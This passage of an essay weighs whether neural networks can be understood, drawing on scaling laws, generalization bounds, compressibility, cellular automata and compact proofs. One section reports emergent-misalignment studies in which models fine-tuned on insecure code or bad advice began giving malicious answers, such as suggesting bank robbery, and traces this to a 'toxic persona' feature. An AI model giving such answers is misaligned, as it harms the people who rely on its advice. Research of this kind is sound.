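Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) to show how sensitive networks are, but it also shows how much the level of description matters. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, they trained a small network to sort photographs into ten categories. They then trained it again, changing only one starting weight, by the smallest amount the computer could store. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training images, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

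They repeated this with 100 networks, changing a different weight in each, and compared the results with those of other changes. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which measures how far the networks' accuracies typically were from the average.

| What differed between the networks | Spread in accuracy | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All the starting weights | 0.23 percentage points | 10.7% |
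| The order of the training images | 0.25 percentage points | 10.6% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 percentage points | 10.6% |

Someone who knows how a network was trained and has seen the results of a few runs can predict the accuracy of the next network trained the same way to within about half a percentage point, but not which photographs it will get wrong. If two networks each get about 10% of the photographs wrong and disagree on 10.6% of them, up to about half of one network's mistakes may be on photographs that the other gets right.

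Knowing the recipe therefore gives engineers only a partial understanding of these networks. From experience with the recipe, they may be able to tell a hospital how often a network of this kind will misread a scan, but they have to study the particular network to explain why it misread a particular patient's scan.

The experiment does not show that a finished network is impossible to understand, since a researcher with both sets of weights could still investigate why the networks disagree about a certain photograph. Training is also not always this sensitive to small changes. When Summers and Dinneen tried models without a hidden layer, the tiny change never altered a prediction, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that small numerical differences grow quickly at first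 until something limits their growth, and that they do not grow at all if the step size is small enough.

### Predicting the loss of a larger model

The most successful predictions about large models concern the loss. Within a family of similar architectures, the loss on new text falls predictably as developers use more weights, data and computing. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws. They are power laws, which means that multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor.

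Suppose a developer trains three models, each with enough data and computing power, and gets the first three losses in this table. The numbers are made up. The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gives the correct next token.

| Number of weights | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 10 million | 3.20 | 4.1% |
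| 100 million | 2.56 | 7.7% |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The loss of a model with N weights is 4 × (N/1,000,000)^−0.097, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.8. The developer can use this formula to forecast the loss of the largest model before training it. The law cannot hold at every size, because the loss would then approach zero, and no model can predict text perfectly.

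A scaling law provides a modest kind of understanding. Making a model larger causes its loss to fall, and someone who knows the law can predict the effect of that change. But they can't use the law to predict what would happen with a different kind of training text. Their position is similar to that of the person in Skow's example who knew that acid had turned the litmus paper red, but not how.

The developer also had to train the smaller models to find the exponent, −0.097. Simon and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably calculate such exponents in advance from the data and architecture, though some researchers have made early progress. Many researchers attribute the exponents to the structure of the data, but the architecture and learning rule may matter too. The earlier arithmetic examples also showed that people cannot tell from a model's loss which tasks it will be able to perform.

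### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Their examples were 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code and also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this "emergent misalignment".

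*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in the models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The researchers also tried similar training sets. The effect did not appear with secure code, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. So insecure code was not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent reason for writing it mattered.

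In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. All eight kinds of bad advice led to misaligned answers. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

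The effect surprised researchers even though they knew how gradient descent worked and could read all the training examples. Wang and colleagues think it is surprising because people describe what the model was trained to do in one set of terms, such as "writing insecure code", and the result in another, such as "being generally evil". Researchers can't tell from the training method and examples alone which of these descriptions is relevant to what the model learns.

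To find out, they compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked those whose activity had increased most and tested which ones affected the model's answers. The most influential one was active in texts about toxic characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In some cases, they could predict from the feature's activity that a way of training would cause misalignment before it showed in the model's answers, which is a kind of prediction people could not make from the training recipe alone.

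*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the relevant patterns of activity are already in the model before fine-tuning, and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data draw on the same ones. Removing these patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misalignment. Applying the same removal to the changes in the weights, instead of the activity, made almost no difference.

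In hindsight, the training recipe suggests an explanation. A language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, including villains. A model that gives bad answers for no stated reason may be imitating a character who would do that, and that character would probably give harmful advice about money too. A teacher who shows a class insecure code is a different character, which explains why the security course made a difference. Someone who accepts this explanation can use it to predict the results of similar changes.

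But this explanation is incomplete. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents of the kind used in training for the source of the features and, as expected, found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The format apparently matters too, and the villain explanation alone does not account for this.

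Some questions also produce far more misaligned answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted some of this variation from a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. This is further evidence that a model's answers depend on what it had already learned, not only on the new examples.

People do not know a consequence until somebody has worked it out, as Fermat's mistake showed. A defender of the training recipe can say that people had not thought hard enough about its consequences. This may be true, but critics could say the same about the weights.

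### Why networks do well on new examples

Networks often have enough weights to memorise their training data, and can even memorise images with random labels. They still often do well on new examples, although traditional textbooks warn that such flexible models will do badly. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that decades-old theories can explain this.

Wilson starts with a much simpler model than a neural network, a polynomial such as y = w0 + w1·x + w2·x² + …, up to a high power of x. The loss includes a penalty for large coefficients that is stronger for higher powers. If the observations lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial will have coefficients near zero for all but the first two terms. If they are pure noise, it will have as many terms as it takes to pass through them. So a model can be flexible enough to memorise noise and still fit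 a simple pattern when there is one. Wilson thinks that neural networks are similarly biased towards simple solutions.

One can put this into numbers. Suppose someone compresses a trained classifier to a file of C bits, using a method they chose in advance. Let e be its error rate on n independently chosen training examples. Then, with 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

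e + √((0.69·C + 2·ln C + 3) / 2n)

If a classifier makes no mistakes on a million training examples and compresses to 40,000 bits, the limit on its error rate for new examples is about 12%. With four million examples, it would be about 6%. But reproducing a million random labels from ten categories takes about 3.3 million bits, which puts the limit above 100%. The formula then gives no guarantee, which is correct because random labels can't be predicted. Wilson reports that researchers have used this approach to show that a network with millions of weights would be wrong about at most 16.6% of new images from the same ten-category set that Summers and Dinneen used.

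This explains why good results on training data carry over to new data. It also supports the critics' suspicion that people exaggerate how strange neural networks are. But how well a network compresses can be measured only after training, so the formula does not explain why training finds such simple solutions. Wilson offers some reasons, such as that simple solutions may greatly outnumber the others in a large network, but says the question is still open.

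The formula also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. A model that has learned to write insecure code will write more of it, as one would expect, but the formula doesn't predict what the model will suggest to someone who needs money.

Wilson does not claim that people fully understand these networks. He leaves open why they are so good at learning useful ways to represent images and text, and how language models learn new tasks from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights.

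### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues more ambitiously predict a mathematical theory of training that would resemble physics, which they call "learning mechanics". Like Stein and Raidl, they stress that people can measure everything that happens during training. They write that "the central challenge is not opacity, but complexity," and expect the theory to handle this complexity by describing totals and averages, as physicists describe a gas by its pressure.

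One example is the step size in gradient descent. Near a low point, the loss is often shaped roughly like a bowl. If the bowl has curvature c and the step size is s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − s·c. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, this factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, it is −1.5, and the weights end up further away after each step. The weights stop converging when the curvature reaches 2/s, which is 20 in this case.

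In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/s, the limit beyond which one might expect training to fail, and then stayed near it. Researchers can now explain why it stays there. The swings push the weights towards flatter parts of the loss. From this they can predict that halving the step size will let the curvature rise about twice as high. They still cannot fully explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

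Simon and colleagues admit that people still have only a primitive understanding of training, and that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error. They hope that researchers will answer ten major questions in the next decade, including how to calculate the exponents in scaling laws. Their optimism is compatible with the view that some learning opacity is permanent, because a theory could predict the curvature and the average loss even if nobody could ever predict the path of each weight.

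The table compares what the two optimistic papers offer.

| Question | Wilson's argument | Learning mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Will the network do well on new examples of the same kind? | Sets a limit on its error rate once someone has trained it | Aims to explain why training finds solutions that work on new examples |
| How much lower will the loss of a larger model be? | Is consistent with scaling laws | Can forecast it from smaller models, and aims to do so without them |
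| Which photographs will this network get wrong? | Does not say | Does not aim to say |
| Why did insecure code lead to malicious answers? | Does not say | Could help, but not on its own |

Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics by itself will be too low-level to deal with meaning. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, much as physics works alongside biology.

They also compare the study of training to evolutionary theory, which helps biologists make sense of what they find inside animals. This comparison does not favour the critic, because Charles Darwin's theory helps explain why animals have hearts but would not have told anyone that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit. William Harvey worked that out by dissecting animals and tying off their blood vessels, and published it in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's *On the Origin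 of Species*.

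## Whether "not understood" means anything when no short explanation exists

William Harvey could state his discovery about the heart in a sentence. Someone who takes a network apart may never be able to do the same, because the only accurate explanation of what the network does might be as long as the list of its weights. This gives critics another argument against calling a network "not understood". The phrase implies that there is something left to find, but if a network has no explanation shorter than itself, anyone with the weights already has everything there is to find.

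### Three rules for tic-tac-toe and no list for Go

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording point out that a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Nobody has such a list for Go. They estimate that Go has about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves per game and 100 possibilities per move. A rule that excluded half of these would still leave 5 × 10^1599. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording think that any small set of rules would leave out a lot about how to play better.

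They describe this as a difference in compressibility, and expect networks that deal with the everyday world to be even less compressible than networks that play Go. In one of their examples, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle, so a system that knows about balloons has to store them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks that classify ordinary photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

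Lillicrap and Kording think the physics of gases is a misleading model for explaining the brain. Temperature and pressure allow accurate predictions about a gas without any information about individual atoms. But those atoms are interchangeable and have a short memory, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of events since the animal's birth. A trained network resembles the brain in this respect, because training adjusts each weight separately.

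This is a good reason not to assume that a short description exists, but it doesn't show that there is none. Krakauer and colleagues mention flocks of birds, whose behaviour evolved in a complicated world. One can still describe a flock with three tendencies: each bird keeps some distance from its neighbours, flies in roughly the same direction as they do, and stays close to the group.

Gyges makes a more radical argument that if a system is as optimised as possible and wastes nothing, "the map and the territory are the same size", and the only correct explanation of anything it does is the whole system. Gyges expects this to become a problem as systems improve, and doubts that there is always such a thing as understanding them.

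Existing networks do contain redundant parts, however. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues shrank a well-known image classifier from 240 megabytes to 6.9 without making it less accurate. The small network that adds modulo 113 even improved when researchers removed nearly everything except its five circles. Large networks have therefore not yet reached the point where no shorter description is possible, although neither result shows that they have explanations people can follow.

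### Short programs, short calculations and short accounts

A "short explanation" could be a short program, a quick calculation, or an account that a person can follow. People who argue from compressibility tend to treat these as the same thing.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, stress that this definition ignores the program's running time. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a single line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs are more than ten bits shorter than a string of n bits, and each can print only one string, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of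 that length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No program can calculate this complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a billion bits. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. If the calculating program were too long for this to work, a larger number would do. People can therefore show that something has a short program by writing one, but they usually cannot show that it has none.

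A short program for Go may be of little use. As in chess, a program that tried every continuation would fit on a few pages and play perfectly, but it would never finish in practice. Lillicrap and Kording avoid this objection by asking for a compact way to evaluate a position instantly, which requires speed as well as brevity.

Even when a model's training recipe is a short program, it does not explain the model's behaviour. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules and from games against itself. Its code, the rules and the settings of its random number generator make up a fairly short program that would in principle reproduce its millions of weights. Running this program would take an enormous amount of calculation and produce a strong Go player, but no explanation of its moves. For a language model, the program would be long because it would have to include the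 training text.

Even when a program is short and fast, people can lack an explanation of it that they can reason with. SHA-256, a standard scrambling function for checking whether a file has changed, takes fewer than a hundred lines of code and runs almost instantly. It turns "hello" into a string beginning with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning with 185f8db3. Nobody knows how to predict this change without doing the calculation.

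| Example | Shortest program | Running time | Account a person can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbeatable tic-tac-toe | Short | Almost none | Three rules |
| Perfect Go by trying everything | Short | Impossibly long | None known |
| The output of SHA-256 | Short | Almost none | None known, short of doing the calculation |
| A record of a million coin tosses | About a million bits | Almost none | None for individual tosses |

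An account that people can follow may also be longer than the thing it explains. The "exclusive or" network consists of three formulas, and explaining how it works takes more space than writing them down. In *What does it mean to understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) make a similar objection to Lillicrap and Kording. They imagine comparing a model that has 1,000 weights with 10,000 lines of code, and say that people would still understand the code better. Their paper is an informal list of assertions, but this example is a fair reply to the idea that compactness makes something understandable.

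### Explaining part of something that nobody can shorten

The record of coin tosses has no short description, but people can still answer some questions about it. About half the tosses are heads, and deleting every tenth toss would hardly change this. Nothing in the record explains why toss number 4,127 was heads, but a reader can use it to make a good estimate of the proportion of heads in the next thousand tosses.

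A network might store a huge collection of facts, including facts about balloons, and use them in a way that people can describe briefly. In the same way, nobody can shorten a telephone directory's million names and numbers very much, but one sentence is enough to explain how to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order. Someone who understands this can also predict what will happen if a printer swaps two pages. A person can understand Claude's route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, for example, without knowing every city the model has stored.

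The balloons are therefore good evidence that no short description will reproduce everything a network does, but much weaker evidence that a particular behaviour has no short explanation. The neuroscientist Lindsay replies to Lillicrap and Kording along these lines in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). She admits that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description of every trained network, but thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values. However, a description could be shorter than that list and still be far too long to read.

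### When there is no faster way than running it

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to work out its state after a million steps much faster than running all of them. He has suggested that such processes explain why people find complex systems so hard to understand.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld object that people rarely want to know every detail. They tested this idea on one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

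Under Wolfram's rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look random, but solid blocks of black cells behave simply. The cell at each end of a block has a white neighbour, so it turns white, while the cells between them stay black. A block of 101 black cells therefore loses two cells at every step and is 21 cells wide after 40 steps, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

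Israeli and Goldenfeld turned this kind of observation into an exact coarse-grained description. They divided the row into groups of three cells and called a group black only if all three cells were black. Every three steps of the original rule then correspond to one step of a much simpler rule, in which a group stays black only if it and both neighbouring groups are black. The description leaves out everything smaller than three cells, but one can use it to predict the large blocks without simulating the rest.

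They found some exact coarse-grained description for 240 of the 256 rules, though many are less useful than this one. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, but rule 110 is, because it can carry out any computation a computer can. The only predictable description they found for rule 110 captures just the trivial fact that the pattern white, black, white, black, white never appears after the starting row. They had more success with a 14-colour automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can also carry out any computation. After filling in some entries its designers had left open, they found a four-colour description that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

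Wolfram recognises that irreducible systems can have some "superficial reducibility", and might count these descriptions as examples of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld answer that nobody has clearly defined the difference between superficial and true reducibility. They think that the system determines which coarse-grained descriptions are valid, and that people choose among them according to their interests. Whether a shortcut is superficial seems to depend on the question. For example, the short description fully answers how wide a black block will be, but doesn't give the colour of one cell near its edge.

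Israeli and Goldenfeld also present evidence that nearly all automata have such descriptions on a large enough scale. They think this is because the same short rule governs every cell, however many cells are grouped together. A trained network has different weights in different places, so we can't carry this result over to networks. Gases are a poor guide to networks for the same reason. But the automata do show that when we have to run a system to get exact answers, it can still be possible to answer some other questions about it by reasoning.

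### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

A researcher who claims to have explained a network can use the explanation to prove something about it. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible inputs right. One can prove this by trying every input, without understanding the networks at all. At the other extreme, one can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% without any computation.

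The researchers found that the networks work in a simple way. Each network averages information across the four positions, giving a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and then mostly copies whatever got the most weight. If the numbers are 60, 57, 57 and 57, 60 gets about 93% of the weight. Even if the other three numbers are all 59, 60 still gets slightly more than half.

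With this knowledge, a proof can skip a lot of calculation. It can treat many inputs as one case if they differ only in small numbers that receive little weight. To be valid, it has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't check. The table gives the average results for three of the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried. The last column estimates how many of the network's numbers the proof still has to use without explaining them.

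| Method of proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Use the network's division into separate parts to check far fewer inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the account of weighting and copying | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, so an explanation has to be judged by both the length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee. When the researchers left out a trick based on knowing which quantities hardly vary, the guarantee fell to 34.9%, although the proof stayed about the same length, at 2 million operations. The guarantee was generally stronger for networks that fitted the simple account of weighting more closely. A short proof therefore tends to give a stronger guarantee when the explanation behind it is true of the network.

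Gross and colleagues also found that although each part of a network deviates slightly from the account, these deviations mostly cancel out. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that cannot show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. In some of the shorter proofs, such allowances reduced the guarantee to practically nothing. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason that people could follow for why the errors cancel, though one could always do the full calculation and see that they do.

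In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that add modulo 59 by the Pizza procedure. These networks have a hidden layer that doubles an angle, which earlier researchers had confirmed only by testing the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does this. Each hidden unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which gives the score the network needs.

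From this they could quickly prove that the approximation was off by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the circle. The actual errors were only 3% to 5%. They blame the difference on their own incomplete understanding, because overlaps between the rectangles partly make up for the gaps between them, and they know no quick way to calculate this effect. So the proof shows how much is missing from the explanation and, in this case, where to look for it.

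The method can also help to choose between rival explanations. Two teams had disagreed about how certain networks combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of objects. Five cards, for example, have 120 permutations, and the network has to name the one that results from doing two of them in succession. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn both explanations into proofs, but could not get a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation, which combines elements of both, guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in a third of the time it takes to try every input. Their checking program does not assume that an explanation is true, so the guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be weak.

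These are modest results on tiny networks. A proof with 2 million operations is also much too long for a person to read, although the explanation it relies on takes only a few sentences. Any proof also needs a precise definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers and very hard to give for writing a good poem. But where success can be defined precisely, the claim that people do not fully understand a network becomes measurable. It means that they have no proof that is both much shorter than trying every input and nearly as strong.

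### Not yet, not by humans, or not at all

Lillicrap and Kording consider that people may eventually understand networks that recognise objects, that only a superhuman intelligence might, or that understanding them may be impossible. If it is impossible, they suggest looking for a proof. "Not understood" can therefore mean that nobody has found an explanation yet, that one exists but no human could follow it, or that none exists.

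All of these claims can be true or false if they name a question and a standard. For example, the earlier test for the neuron that responds to academic citations and Korean text requires one page to let a reader predict, nine times out of ten, whether the neuron will be active. A page of 3,000 characters from a set of 100 can be written in 10^6000 ways. For each possible page, either some reader could pass the test with its help or nobody could. So "no such page exists" is a definite claim, even though nobody could try all the pages, and a single page that worked would disprove it.

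"No explanation exists" means almost nothing without a standard for what counts as an explanation. A critic can call the full list of weights an explanation, and someone else can reject anything longer than a sentence.

The table shows what could count for and against each claim about the neuron.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet understood: a usable page exists, but nobody has written it | Partial accounts that improve as research continues | Someone has already written the page, or a proof shows that none could work |
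| Not understandable by humans: an account exists, but no person could use it | A machine passes the test with the account, and trained people given the same account fail | A person passes |
| No explanation exists: no account of the required length works for anyone | A complete search of all accounts of some kind, or a mathematical proof | Any account that works |

A test of whether an explanation is merely beyond humans would have to give the machine too little computing time to run the network itself. Otherwise the machine could pass without using the explanation. The test would also have to allow for bad writing, since people may fail with a confusing explanation but do well with a clearer version.

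The hardest claim to establish is that no explanation exists. Years of failing to find one are only weak evidence, because researchers may have looked for the wrong kind. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not find a coarse-grained description for 16 of their 256 rules, and said they did not know whether this was because of limited computing power or "something deeper". For small systems, researchers can at least check every description of a certain form, though this rules out only those descriptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked all two-colour descriptions that group up to four cells.

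Some of a system's behaviour can also have a short explanation while other behaviour has none. Cryptographers understand well why SHA-256 scrambles its input, and they expect about half of all inputs to produce an output whose first bit is 1. As far as anyone knows, no explanation would let them predict that bit for a particular input without computing the hash. Likewise, there may be a short explanation of how a language model names a country's capital but none of why it produces one adjective rather than another.

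If no short explanation of the adjective exists, the critics are right that researchers have nothing more to find on that question. It would then be misleading to call the choice "not understood" if that suggested, as with an unsolved crime, that there is an answer to be found. But people still couldn't say how the choice would change with a different prompt without trying it, so in the working sense they would not understand it. Anyone who has to rely on the model would want to know that no amount of study will help. Lindsay similarly says of networks in general that if extensive analysis showed simple accounts to be mostly out of reach, this would itself be a relevant finding.

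The critics also cannot assume that a network lacks a short explanation just because nobody has found one. Before 2023, a person who printed all the weights of the network that adds modulo 113 would have seen tables of decimals, and could not have told by looking at them whether the network used a method or had only memorised thousands of sums.
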